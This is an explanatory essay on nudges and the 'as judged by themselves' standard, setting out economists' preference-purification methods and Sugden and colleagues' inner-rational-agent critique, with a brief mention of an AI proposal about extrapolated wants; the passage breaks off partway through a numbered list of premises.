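# The "as judged by themselves" standard for nudges, the preference purification critique, and what the dispute means for AI

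## Nudges and the promise to make people better off by their own judgement (2003–2008)

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that alters what people choose without removing any option or changing its cost much. Examples include putting the fruit ahead of the cake in a cafeteria line and signing new employees up for a pension plan that they can leave whenever they like. Banning cake or taxing it heavily is not a nudge. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the word this meaning in their book *Nudge* (2008). They call anyone who decides how options appear to others a choice architect, such as the cafeteria director or an employer who sets a default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing.

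Governments took up the idea within a few years. Sunstein (2013) recalls in *The Storrs Lectures* that, while he headed the White House office that reviews federal regulation, an executive order required American agencies to consider warnings, disclosure and default rules. Britain's prime minister, David Cameron, set up a Behavioural Insights Team to do similar work.

Some nudges, such as those against littering, are meant to benefit other people. The long argument in economics and philosophy is about nudges meant to benefit the chooser. Thaler and Sunstein promised that these would leave people better off by their own judgement. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, replied that this promise assumes a consistent, rational agent hidden inside each person, and that psychology gives no support for such an agent. AI has a version of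 the same problem. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

### Preferences and frames

In economics a preference is a ranking. Someone who prefers an apple to a Mars bar ranks the apple higher, and economists usually infer this from which one she takes when she can have either. In the standard theory, the ranking is also stable and depends only on what the person ends up with, not on the context of the choice. Economists can then use choices to measure welfare. If Ann takes the apple when she could have had the Mars bar, an economist with no opinion about diets can conclude that the apple leaves her better off.

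The usual ground for that last step, according to Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*, is a belief that people choose well for themselves, or at least better than anyone else would choose for them. (Some people defend free choice on grounds of autonomy instead: we are entitled to our own mistakes. John Stuart Mill mixed the two arguments.)

We can infer Ann's welfare from her choices only if they reveal a single ranking of the options. A frame is a feature of presentation, such as order, default or wording, that affects a choice without changing the options. Suppose Ann takes the apple under one frame and the Mars bar under another. Her choices now imply two contradictory rankings, so we cannot infer from them which snack is better for her. A preference that changes with the frame is called context-dependent.

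Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect*, found a clean case using coffee mugs. They randomly divided 77 students at Simon Fraser University into three groups. Sellers received a mug and indicated whether they would give it up at each of a series of prices from $0 to $9.25. Choosers received nothing and indicated whether they would rather have a mug or the cash at each price. Buyers indicated whether they would pay each price for a mug. Sellers and choosers faced the same two outcomes, going home with either a mug or some money, yet the median seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12. The buyers' median was $2.87, close to the choosers', so the gap came mainly from sellers' reluctance to part with a mug they had owned for a few minutes, rather than from buyers' reluctance to spend. A repeat with 117 students at the University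 of British Columbia, with the price tags left on the mugs, gave medians of $7.00 for sellers, $3.50 for choosers and $2.00 for buyers.

The two valuations came from different students, so no student contradicted herself. But because the students were assigned to their roles at random, we can infer that a typical student offered five dollars would keep the mug as a seller and take the money as a chooser.

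A few minutes of ownership is hard to defend as a good reason for doubling a mug's value, and Infante and colleagues do not defend it. They ask whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, but the data do not show which. They contrast the mug with household energy, where rival suppliers sell an identical product under different tariffs and many customers fail to pick the cheapest. It seems safe to call that a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price whatever the customer thinks. Mugs and snacks have no such independent ranking.

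In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) report a field experiment in which they offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered a week later. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. Some employees ordered just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most people would be hungry. The researchers promised delivery at one of those two times, independently of when the employee ordered. The share who ordered fruit in each group was as follows.

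| | Delivery after lunch | Delivery in late afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered after lunch | 74% | 44% |
| Ordered in late afternoon | 56% | 22% |

The difference between the columns makes sense, because a person who expects to be hungry next Tuesday at five may have good reason to order something filling. The difference between the rows is harder to justify, because the hour at which someone places an order has no bearing on what she will enjoy a week later, yet it changed the share of fruit by about 20 percentage points. Later research gives reason for some caution about the size of hunger effects. *The impact of hunger on indulgent food choices* (Otterbring, Folwarczny and Gasiorowska, 2024) describes the literature as mixed and reports only a weak association between hunger and indulgent choices among 461 people, based on their own reports of hunger. The study did not repeat the Amsterdam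 design, though, and even a small effect is a problem for welfare economics if some people's orders depend on when they place them.

### The cafeteria argument

Economists had tended to treat paternalism as something to avoid. Paternalism ordinarily means intervening for a person's own good on the ground that her judgement is failing. Sunstein and Thaler use the word more loosely, for any attempt to make people better off by influencing their choices. Their "libertarian paternalism" keeps every option open and makes it easy to opt out.

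Sunstein and Thaler first deny that people almost always choose in their own best interest. A chess novice playing an expert, for example, loses because he chooses badly, and a few hints would help him. They then give evidence that defaults strongly affect what people choose. When one American company began to enrol new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically, initial participation rose from 49 percent to 86 percent. In New Jersey, the default car insurance policy was cheap and included no right to sue, and about 20 percent of drivers paid extra for the full right. In Pennsylvania, the default policy included that right at a higher premium, and 75 percent of drivers kept it. Sunstein and Thaler see no reason to believe that drivers in the two states differ that much in how they inherently value the right to sue.

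The central argument is about a cafeteria whose director notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. Something has to come early, so she cannot avoid affecting what people eat. Sunstein and Thaler give her four policies to consider. She could arrange the food to make customers best off, all things considered, or arrange it at random. She could also try to make them as fat as possible, or give them what she thinks they would choose on their own.

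Hardly anyone would advocate the random order or the fattening one. Opponents of paternalism will want the last policy, which is to give customers what they would choose on their own. Sunstein and Thaler reply that this policy gives the director no guidance. If most customers take whichever of fruit and cake comes first, the director could learn what they would choose on their own only by watching them choose from food in no order at all, which is impossible. In a case like this, they write, the customers' true preferences "do not formally exist". That leaves the policy of trying to make people better off.

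They also reject several ways of avoiding paternalism. An employer who sets no default and makes every employee tick a box is still being paternalistic towards those who would rather not decide. In the cafeteria, forcing a choice isn't possible, because there has to be a menu before anyone can choose from it. Nor can the employer adopt whatever most employees want, if what they want depends on the default.

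It seems indisputable that the cafeteria director influences her customers whatever she does. But she need not be a paternalist, even on Sunstein and Thaler's loose definition, because that definition depends on her aim. A director who orders the trays by profit margin, or by how quickly they can be refilled, affects what people eat without trying to improve their lives. Sunstein and Thaler reject profit as a goal for a cafeteria with a captive clientele, such as a school's, but their objection is moral and doesn't show that every director must be a paternalist. It is safer to conclude that a director who cares about her customers cannot meet her responsibility by standing back. This is much weaker than the claim that anti-paternalism is incoherent, though it may be all that a practical case for nudging requires.

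In the same year, Colin Camerer and co-authors defended a related idea, "asymmetric paternalism". They favoured measures that greatly help people who make mistakes but burden fully rational people very little, such as a cooling-off period after a door-to-door sale, which lets impulsive buyers cancel and barely affects careful ones. This version can be defended without showing that influence is unavoidable, but it requires knowing which buyers are making a mistake.

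### "As judged by themselves"

In the 2003 article, Thaler and Sunstein left "better off" rather open. They recommended weighing the costs and benefits of outcomes, and declined to take sides in disputes over what welfare is. *Nudge* is more definite. Its first chapter says the aim is to "make choosers better off, *as judged by themselves*" (italics in the original). Thaler and Sunstein then set out to show that people often make bad decisions, ones they would not have made if they had "paid full attention and possessed complete information ...". All of these conditions except full attention were already in the 2003 article.

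Sunstein and Thaler's examples illustrate each condition. The University of Chicago once made paying for parking out of pre-tax income the default for its staff. They suspected that if this had required a form, many professors, probably including themselves, would have left the form in their offices and kept overpaying through inattention. A man who eats a high-fat diet for years, with no warning sign before his heart attack, lacks information. Few households could work out their best lifetime savings rate even if they tried, because they lack the cognitive ability. Tom, a dieter at a business dinner, has planned on one glass of wine and no dessert, but then the host orders a second bottle and the waiter wheels up the dessert cart, so keeping to his plan takes self-control.

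The preference a person would act on if she met all four conditions is her latent preference. A choice architect who follows the standard serves that preference, setting aside the architect's own opinion and, where necessary, the person's actual choice. Thaler and Sunstein use the clause to answer the complaint that they want to run other people's lives. Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, finds the same idea a few pages later, where they contrast people's own preferences with those of "some bureaucrat", and again in a passage on cigarettes and fast food. He also quotes a 2015 book in which Thaler, irritated with critics who kept missing the clause, insisted that he and Sunstein only wanted to reduce "what people would themselves call errors".

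Researchers can sometimes ask people directly which option they prefer. Shlomo Benartzi and Thaler invited employees to bring in their latest retirement statements and showed them the likely retirement income from three unlabelled portfolios. One was the employee's own, and the other two matched the average and median choices of their colleagues. Only 20 percent preferred their own portfolio to the median one. This is about as close as the early literature comes to people judging for themselves that they had chosen poorly, and Sunstein and Thaler make good use of it.

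But the same pair of researchers also asked savers to divide their money between a stock fund and a bond fund. Savers who saw the distribution of annual returns put about 40 percent into stocks, while those who saw thirty-year returns simulated from the same annual figures put in 90 percent. Asking people for their own judgement also involves framing, because the options have to be presented to them in some way.

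### The planner, the doer and the bowl of cashews

Self-control differs from the other three conditions. More attention, knowledge or computing power gives a person a better view of her options, but to say that she lacks self-control, one must first decide which of her conflicting desires she should act on.

Thaler and Sunstein handle this with a model of two selves, an idea Thaler had earlier applied to saving. In their words, the planner "is trying to promote your long-term welfare" but has to cope with a strong-willed doer, who lives in the present and feels its temptations. They liken the doer to Homer Simpson. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), in its background paper for Thaler's Nobel prize, describes the planner-doer model as an early example of the two-system models now common in psychology.

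Their best-known illustration is a dinner party at Thaler's, where the guests were eating cashews from a large bowl so fast that they were going to spoil their appetites. Thaler took the bowl away to the kitchen, and the guests thanked him, though they could still have gone there for more. Their gratitude is odd on the standard theory, since a person who does not want more nuts can stop eating them, and moving the bowl only makes an option less convenient. It makes sense if each guest had two selves, a planner who wanted to save room for dinner and a doer who kept eating while the bowl was within reach. Sugden, who is generally critical of the clause, accepts that these guests wanted the outcome towards which Thaler nudged them.

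One can get a similar conflict from a short calculation, without assuming two selves at all. Read and van Leeuwen use a formula in which a person values a stream of benefits u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on at

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

Here δ is the ordinary discount factor, and β, a number below 1, further reduces the value of anything later than the present. Suppose β is one half and δ is 1. The healthy snack, fruit, yields 25 in the period when she eats it and 200 in the next, while the unhealthy one, chocolate, yields 100 in each. If she is about to eat, the fruit is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the chocolate 100 + 50 = 150, so she takes the chocolate. If delivery is one period away, β applies to both periods. The fruit is then worth half of 225, or 112.5, and the chocolate half of 200, or 100, so she orders the fruit, even though her tastes are the same in both decisions.

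The Amsterdam employees behaved much like this. A week after the employees ordered, the researchers returned at the promised time and let everyone choose again. Of the 99 people who had ordered fruit, about 70 switched to an unhealthy snack. Only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit. Someone who sides with the planner will say that the orders expressed these people's real judgement and that the doer took over when the chocolate arrived.

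But the orders themselves depended on the time of day. Everyone was choosing a snack a week ahead, which is clearly a decision for the planner, yet people who ordered in the late afternoon chose less fruit than people who ordered in the early afternoon. Thaler and Sunstein could answer that hunger distorted the late-afternoon orders, and perhaps it did, but nothing in the planner-doer model shows that people think more clearly about next week's snack when they are full than when they are hungry. For a delivery at five o'clock, one might well trust the hungry planner more.

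### The missing preference

In 2003 Sunstein and Thaler argued that a cafeteria director could not give customers what they would choose on their own, because they had no preference independent of how the food was displayed. In 2008 Thaler and Sunstein told her to go by the customers' own judgement. She cannot infer that judgement from their choices, because those depend on the display. She has to work out what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. As Sugden points out, this helps her only if choices made under those conditions do not depend on the display.

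People may lack a firm preference between their options even when they are well informed and have self-control. For example, a customer who likes cake and fruit about equally, knows how each affects her health and can easily resist either may still take whichever she reaches first. Sunstein and Thaler described people like her in 2003, when they listed the reasons why defaults work. They observed that some savers might understand their pension plans and still go along with the default because they have no firm preference that conflicts with it.

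Dividing up the cases does not rescue Thaler and Sunstein's position, because they need the same customer both to have a settled preference and to lack one. Some people, like the professor with the parking form or the guests with the cashews, have a settled preference but fail to act on it. The "as judged by themselves" standard has real content for them, but so does the policy that the cafeteria argument dismissed, because the director can give them what they would choose on their own if they made no mistakes. The dismissal holds only for people with no settled preference, and the director has no judgement of theirs to serve.

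Careful thought might give the undecided customer a preference she did not have before, but which one might depend on whether she heard first about the arteries or about the taste. Economists had been devising ways to compute latent preferences from inconsistent choices since 2001, and anyone who uses these methods must first decide which effects of presentation to count as errors.

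## Methods for working out what people would choose without error (2001–2012)

The idea that people's real preferences may differ from the ones they act on is older than behavioural economics. In a 1977 essay, "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour", the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from her true ones. Manifest preferences are those her behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

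Harsanyi, a utilitarian, asked which preferences a society should count when it adds up its members' welfare. He answered that it should count their true preferences, except antisocial ones such as those that spring from envy or malice. A definition was enough because he did not have to work out any particular person's true preferences. A doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient does have to work them out, as does a cafeteria director following *Nudge*.

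Infante and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, use the term "preference purification" for economists' methods of working out what people would choose without error. The analyst removes the effects of supposed mistakes from a person's observed choices and treats what remains as the person's latent preference. These methods belong to behavioural welfare economics, which tries to measure how well off people are when their choices are inconsistent.

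### A rule that never overrules choice

Bernheim and Rangel proposed the most cautious method in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008; journal version 2009). They set aside the question of what a person really wants and defined her welfare by her choices alone.

The analyst needs to know what she would choose from each set of options under each "ancillary condition", their term for a frame in a broad sense that includes the time of choice. Option x then ranks above option y only if she never chooses y when x is available. In their notation,

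x P* y if and only if y ∉ C(X, d) for every situation (X, d) in which X contains both x and y.

Here X is the set of options on offer, d is the ancillary condition, and C(X, d) is whatever she is willing to choose in that situation.

Suppose a cafeteria sells cake, apples and crisps, and the director can put either the cake or the apples at the front. One customer chooses as follows.

| On offer | Cake at the front | Apples at the front |
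|---|---|---|
| Cake, apple, crisps | Cake | Apple |
| Cake, apple | Cake | Apple |
| Cake, crisps | Cake | Cake |
| Apple, crisps | Apple | Apple |

The customer never takes crisps when she could have cake or an apple, so cake and apples both rank above crisps. But her choice between cake and an apple depends on which of the two displays she sees, so neither ranks above the other. The director wanted to know which of these two to put at the front, but has learned only that the customer is worse off if crisps are all that is left.

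Bernheim and Rangel accept this. They want to respect choice where it gives clear guidance and "to live with whatever ambiguity remains". If a person chooses an option under any condition that the analyst counts, they rank none of her other available options above it. So if the director counts the choices under both displays, no arrangement of the trays can improve on what her customers take. Anyone who claims to improve on others' choices, as Thaler and Sunstein do, must be assuming that some choices are better guides to welfare than others, and Bernheim and Rangel would like that assumption stated openly.

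Any rule that ranks more options than P* must sometimes overrule a choice. Suppose a rule ranks cake above apples where P* does not. Then there must be some situation in which the customer could have had cake but was willing to take an apple, and the rule would treat that choice as a mistake.

The requirement that y is *never* chosen when x is available, even from a larger menu, also stops the ranking from going round in a circle. A customer offered two snacks at a time might take cake over an apple, an apple over crisps, and crisps over cake, so a ranking built only from pairs would be circular. P* cannot be circular, because she must also choose one when offered all three. If P* ranked another snack above each one, she could never choose any of them from that menu.

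The rule can leave many options open. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who picks strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. They allow that, when faced with thirty jars, she could be better off either with nothing, which she chose, or with the strawberry jam, which she takes in every simpler case. It is hard to see how her choices alone could settle which is better for her.

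To apply this method, the analyst must first decide what counts as an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature of the situation would stay the same if somebody else did the choosing. A car's colour would, so it is part of the option. The time at which a person decides belongs to the act of choosing, so it is an ancillary condition. By this test, the Amsterdam office workers' hunger when their snacks arrived was part of the option, but their hunger when they ordered was an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel do not insist on the test, and their rule works however the analyst makes the distinction.

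They also prove that as framing effects become small, their ranking approaches the one an economist would get by ignoring those effects. But when the effects are large, which is when the rule is most needed, it may rank very few options.

### Deleting suspect choices

The rule can rank more options if an analyst first deletes some of the situations, because fewer situations mean fewer conflicts. In the cafeteria example, if we delete the four choices made with the cake at the front, apples rank above cake, because in the remaining four the customer always takes an apple when both are available. If we delete the other four instead, cake ranks above apples. Since deletion can produce either ranking, the analyst needs a good reason for choosing which situations to delete.

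Bernheim and Rangel delete a situation mainly when the person misunderstood her options, for example because she failed to notice one or wrongly forecast its consequences. They imagine a man who chooses x when someone describes the options aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, or that he is blind, we will go by his choice of x. In earlier work on addiction, they had argued from neuroscience that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when the user meets cues he associates with the drug. They would therefore go by choices he makes away from those cues, such as commitments he makes in advance. An American visitor to Britain who looks only to the left before stepping into the road is also making a mistake, and we can see this without a theory of his tastes.

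The cafeteria customer may not have misunderstood anything, since she can see both snacks and knows what they are. But suppose she tends to overlook whatever is at the back. She then overlooks the apples under one display and the cake under the other, so both displays are suspect. If we discard the choices she made under both, we have none left to go by. The director would need a third situation, perhaps one in which somebody reads out the menu, but the order of reading might matter too.

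In practice, the analyst decides which situations are suspect, using evidence from psychology or neuroscience, or simply a test of what the person knew. Where there is no hard evidence, Bernheim and Rangel would let the analyst mark a situation as provisionally suspect if reasonable people would probably agree that it hinders clear thinking. Critics can then restore that situation to the analysis and see how much the result changes. Bernheim and Rangel are wary of simply following what a person chooses most often, because she may think best in a rare situation.

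Asking a person which of her own choices should count can hardly give us a neutral verdict. Suppose she orders fruit a day ahead but takes chocolate when the snack arrives. If we ask her before it arrives which of these choices we should respect, she answers at a distance from the chocolate, just as she did when she ordered the fruit. We could also ask her whether that answer should count, and so on without end.

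Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, is readier to take sides. He would go by what people choose when they are well informed, attentive and free of present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards. Bernheim and Rangel point out that one could argue the opposite, that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them and think about it too abstractly in advance. In their view, choices alone cannot decide between these positions. (Bernheim later put the weight elsewhere, on a distinction between what people want for its own sake and their judgements about how to get it.)

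### Correcting a patient's answers

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) considered medical decisions in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*. A doctor may have to choose for a patient who cannot speak for herself, with only her earlier answers to questions about hypothetical gambles as a guide. Bleichrodt and his colleagues thought the doctor should use expected utility theory to make this choice. This means giving each outcome a number, called its utility, and multiplying it by the outcome's probability. The doctor then adds up the results for each gamble and picks the one with the highest total.

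The utilities have to come from the patient's answers. Let death have a utility of 0 and full health a utility of 1. An interviewer asks a patient with chronic pain to imagine a treatment that will either cure her completely or kill her, and asks what chance of a cure would make her indifferent between taking the treatment and living with the pain. If she answers 90 percent, expected utility theory gives life with chronic pain a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Health economists call this the probability equivalence method, or the standard gamble.

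The interviewer can also reverse the question, fixing the chance of a cure at 90 percent and asking her which state of health, if guaranteed, would be just as good as the gamble. If she follows expected utility theory, she will name chronic pain. According to Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, people usually name a better state of health. They are more averse to risk when they state a probability than when they name an outcome.

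Bleichrodt and colleagues put this down to loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. A patient who hears about a certain life with chronic pain, and then has to say what risk she would run to escape it, takes that life as her starting point and sees death as a loss. When she starts from the gamble, she is more likely to see a certain state of health as a gain. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose, represents loss aversion by a number λ. Write v for the utility of life with chronic pain and p for the chance of a cure at which she is indifferent. Leaving aside any distortion of the probabilities, her indifference means that

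p(1 − v) = λ(1 − p)v, and so v = p / (p + λ(1 − p)).

With λ = 1 this gives 0.9 again. But if losses count double for her (λ = 2), v = 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. She asked for a 90 percent chance partly because she gave extra weight to death as a loss.

To correct the patient's answers, the analyst first fits prospect theory to them, which yields her utilities, her loss aversion (λ) and her distortion of probabilities. He then keeps the utilities, sets λ to 1 and calculates expected utility with the true probabilities. In this example, the doctor should use a utility of 0.82 instead of 0.90. Curing the pain is then worth 0.18 instead of 0.10, so a hospital comparing treatments would rate the cure nearly twice as highly. This lower utility fits an earlier argument by Wakker and Stiggelbout, in *Explaining Distortions in Utility Elicitation through the Rank-dependent Model for Risky Choices*,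 that the standard gamble overstates the utility of impaired health.

Bleichrodt and colleagues report an experiment in which their correction removed the discrepancy between the two methods of questioning, though Sugden describes the discrepancy as greatly reduced. He accepts the result as evidence that loss aversion causes the discrepancy, but argues that it is not evidence about the patient's true utilities unless those are already defined as whatever remains after the correction. This seems right, since two thermometers that disagree may agree after an adjustment and both still be wrong. Bleichrodt and colleagues concede that "there is no gold standard for utility". The method still spread. *Correcting Biases in Standard Gamble and Time Tradeoff Utilities* (van Osch, Wakker and colleagues, 2004) applied similar corrections to the answers of 45 healthy people about six states of rheumatoid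 arthritis.

### The Allais gambles

Distorted probabilities matter most in a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais devised. Leonard Savage, the statistician who gave expected utility theory its standard axioms, discussed a version in 1954 in which a person chooses between Gambles 1 and 2, and then, separately, between Gambles 3 and 4.

| | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
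| Gamble 1 | – | 100% | – |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | – | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | – | 90% |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. No set of utilities can justify both preferences. Let nothing have a utility of 0, $2,500,000 a utility of 1 and $500,000 a utility of v. Gamble 1 is better than Gamble 2 if v is greater than 0.10 + 0.89v, or equivalently if 0.11v is greater than 0.10. But then Gamble 3, worth 0.11v, is also better than Gamble 4, worth 0.10.

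Going from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 reduces the chance of winning at least $500,000 from 100 to 99 percent. Going from Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 reduces it from 11 to 10 percent. In both cases the chance of the larger prize rises from zero to 10 percent. Under expected utility theory, losing one percentage point costs the same in either place. In prospect theory, people respond instead to a decision weight w(p), for which Tversky and Kahneman proposed this formula in 1992:

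w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

They estimated γ at 0.61 for gains. At that value, a drop from certainty to 99 percent reduces the weight by about 0.088, roughly ten times the reduction of about 0.009 from a drop from 11 to 10 percent.

With these weights, Gamble 1 is better than Gamble 2 if

v > w(0.10)(1 − v) + w(0.99)v,

which holds when v is above about 0.68. Gamble 4 is better than Gamble 3 if w(0.10) is greater than w(0.11)v, which holds when v is below about 0.95. Anyone whose v lies between those figures will make the two choices that Allais expected.

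Now apply the correction. We keep v and replace the weights with the stated probabilities, so that everything depends on whether 0.11v is greater than 0.10, or in other words whether v is above about 0.91. Suppose a person's answers to other questions put v at 0.80. Her corrected preferences are for Gambles 2 and 4, and someone choosing on her behalf should turn down the certain half million that she said she wanted. If her other answers put v at 0.93, her corrected preferences are for Gambles 1 and 3, and it is her choice of Gamble 4 that has to go. The Allais choices cannot show which of these is right, because they fit any v from 0.68 to 0.95. (Savage first chose Gambles 1 and 4 himself, and on reflection gave up Gamble 4. The correction would agree with him only if his other answers put his v above 0.91.)

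The correction therefore needs good estimates, which a short survey may not supply. Bleichrodt and colleagues used 0.61 in some of their calculations, a figure that comes from other people's choices. An analyst who borrows such values corrects one patient's answers for an average person's distortions. If the patient with chronic pain is not loss averse and simply thinks her life is nearly as good as a healthy one, the doctor who corrects her 0.90 to 0.82 has introduced an error.

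### Heuristics, false beliefs and salience

Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein's 2008 model of choice with frames uses much the same notation as Bernheim and Rangel's. But, as Infante and colleagues describe it, a person in this model has underlying preferences that no frame affects, and rules of thumb that a frame can trigger. A planner who knows the rule of thumb can try to infer the preferences and then choose the frame under which people will act on them.

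Suppose the cafeteria director believes that a customer looks only at the first two snacks and takes the better of them. When the order is cake, crisps, apples, the customer takes the cake. When it is cake, apples, crisps, she takes an apple. The director can infer that the customer prefers apples to cake and cake to crisps, which is a complete ranking from two observations. Under P*, cake and apples would stay unranked, because the customer took each of them when the other was available. The extra information comes entirely from the director's belief about where the customer looks. A customer who prefers cake but tends to take the middle snack unless it is crisps would make the same two choices.

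In papers from 2007 and 2008, Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin looked for mistakes in people's beliefs. They inferred what a person believes from the bets he accepts, assuming he prefers more money to less and a better chance of winning to a worse one. Suppose a gambler who has just seen a fair coin land heads three times would rather have $90 if the next toss is tails than $100 if it is heads. He must mistakenly think tails is more likely. The analyst replaces his belief with the true probability, one half, and concludes that without the mistake he would have taken the $100 bet.

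This is the most persuasive of the corrections because the facts about the coin don't depend on anybody's tastes, but its scope is limited for the same reason. A customer may be wrong about the calories in a slice of cake, but no statistic can show that she is wrong to like it. Kőszegi and Rabin recognized the limits of choices as evidence, and Bernheim and Rangel cite them for the view that choices alone cannot identify preferences.

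Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer (2013) traced inconsistency to attention. In their model, a shopper judges each product by attributes such as price and quality, and gives most weight to those on which the product stands out from the average of the products on offer. A shopper might refuse to pay $20 for a wine in a shop where another wine costs $10, but pay $60 for it in a restaurant where the other costs $50. The $10 difference is more striking beside the shop's lower prices. A rational shopper in the model gives each attribute a constant weight. Infante and colleagues note that an analyst who observes enough of an irrational shopper's choices can recover these constant weights.

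Once he has them, he can say whether the diner was too stingy in the shop or too free with her money in the restaurant. The coffee-mug experiment left that question open about sellers and choosers. He can answer it because the model assumes that everyone has constant weights.

### What each method assumes about the hidden preference

| Method | What the analyst treats as error | What the analyst assumes about the hidden preference |
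|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel, counting every choice | Nothing | Nothing |
| Bernheim and Rangel, with deletions | Choices by people who misunderstood their options | Nothing, except that the remaining choices are better guides |
| Bleichrodt and colleagues | Loss aversion and distorted probabilities | It obeys expected utility theory |
| Salant and Rubinstein | The effects of rules of thumb | It ranks the options in the same way under every frame |
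| Kőszegi and Rabin | False beliefs | It would show in the person's choices if his beliefs were true |
| Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer | Extra attention to whatever stands out | It gives each attribute a constant weight |

Bernheim and Rangel assume the least and leave the most options unranked. The other economists in the table can rank options even when a person's choices between them conflict, but only because they assume that she has a consistent underlying ranking.

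Bleichrodt and colleagues listed "the very existence of true underlying preferences" among their controversial assumptions, and defended the method as the best available when somebody has to decide on the basis of poor data. They blamed the inconsistencies on the survey rather than on irrational patients, and said that where time allowed it would be better for an interviewer to go through the conflicting answers with the patient. Sugden finds two possible readings of their position. The first is that the patient has consistent preferences which the survey fails to capture. The second is that only the public official needs a consistent set of numbers, which the method can supply without uncovering any underlying preferences in the patient.

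More data of the same kind would not show which reading is correct. A customer who has always preferred apples but gets distracted when the cake is closer may make the same choices under every display as a customer with no settled preference. An analyst who assumes a hidden ranking will infer the same ranking for both, although only the first customer has one.

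## The objection that there is no rational agent inside the chooser (1996–2016)

In 1996, before economists had devised any of these methods, Daniel Kahneman objected to the assumption that people have consistent preferences underneath their inconsistent choices. He was commenting on the economist Charles Plott's *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), which proposed that everyone has coherent preferences but has to discover them. Plott called this the "discovered preference hypothesis". People who are new to a task may make biased choices, but with enough practice and enough at stake, their choices come to reflect stable preferences. On this view, we need psychology only to explain choices that deviate from those preferences.

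Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recounts Kahneman's reply. Kahneman thought it "deeply problematic" to treat rational behaviour as normal and look for psychological causes only when people depart from it. He compared this to a science of vision that studied illusions and took accurate sight for granted. In fog, for example, people overestimate distances because they use blur as a sign of distance, which also helps explain how they judge distances correctly on other days.

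The same goes for choices. If a customer takes an apple wherever the director puts it, something in her psychology makes her choose consistently. We cannot assume that a customer who takes whatever is at the front has the same mechanism and that something is blocking it.

Plott's hypothesis is at least testable. Sugden and three colleagues gave people repeated practice at the same choices, with real rewards, and found that violations of expected utility theory often persisted. In *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, Sugden (2015) sums up 25 years of such experiments by saying that some anomalies fade with some kinds of experience. These results are too mixed to support a general claim that practice uncovers a consistent ranking.

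### Hausman's account of preference

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), which mostly defends how economists use preferences, the philosopher Daniel Hausman gave a fuller account of what a purified preference might be. As Infante and colleagues explain, he takes a preference to be a "total subjective comparative evaluation". For example, Jill prefers apples to cake if she ranks apples higher after considering everything she thinks relevant to their value. A preference in this sense is more like a judgement than a feeling, so she can have reasons for it and can get it wrong.

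This account explains why economists expect rational preferences to be consistent. If apples are more valuable than cake, all things considered, and cake is more valuable than crisps, then apples must be more valuable than crisps. And if an apple's place on the counter has no bearing on its value, it cannot change Jill's ranking. But she might think about everything relevant and still be unable to say which of two snacks is more valuable. Her preferences would then be incomplete, which is the technical term for a ranking with gaps. Hausman did not claim that sound reasoning always fills the gaps. He said only that preferences must be complete if they are to settle every choice. (Later, as Johanna Thoma notes in *Reply to Hausman* (2023), he conceded that the constraints of decision theory are idealizations.)

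Hausman treated people's preferences as evidence of their well-being, because people usually have reasonable beliefs about what is good for them. He did not think that well-being consists in satisfying preferences. When inertia, overconfidence or addiction makes the evidence unreliable, economists should try to purify the preferences of mistakes before relying on them.

In a 2010 paper, Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued that nudges other than rational persuasion reduce a person's control over her own evaluations and choices. Infante and colleagues ask who loses control when, say, a default steers an employee into a pension plan. It can hardly be the actual employee, because the inertia that makes the default effective is as much a part of her as her reasoning. It would have to be somebody inside her who reasons without error, responds only to reasons and can always tell which option she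 wants.

They call this figure the inner rational agent and imagine it trapped in a psychological shell. On this picture, the conditions listed in *Nudge* describe faults in the shell. Inattention keeps information from reaching the agent, limited cognitive ability causes errors in its calculations, and weak self-control stops it from carrying out its decisions. Purification is then an attempt to work out what the agent would have done without those faults.

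Infante and colleagues acknowledge that no economist literally believes in an inner rational agent. In their later exchange with Hausman, they say they mean only that purification attributes to everyone the capacity to reach judgements that do not vary with the frame, by reasoning without error.

### Four premises

Without the picture of the shell, the argument runs as follows.

1. A choice architect can use latent preferences as a guide only if they are the same under every frame.
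2. Latent preferences are the person's own judgements, and do not simply copy a ranking that exists outside her, such as an order of prices.
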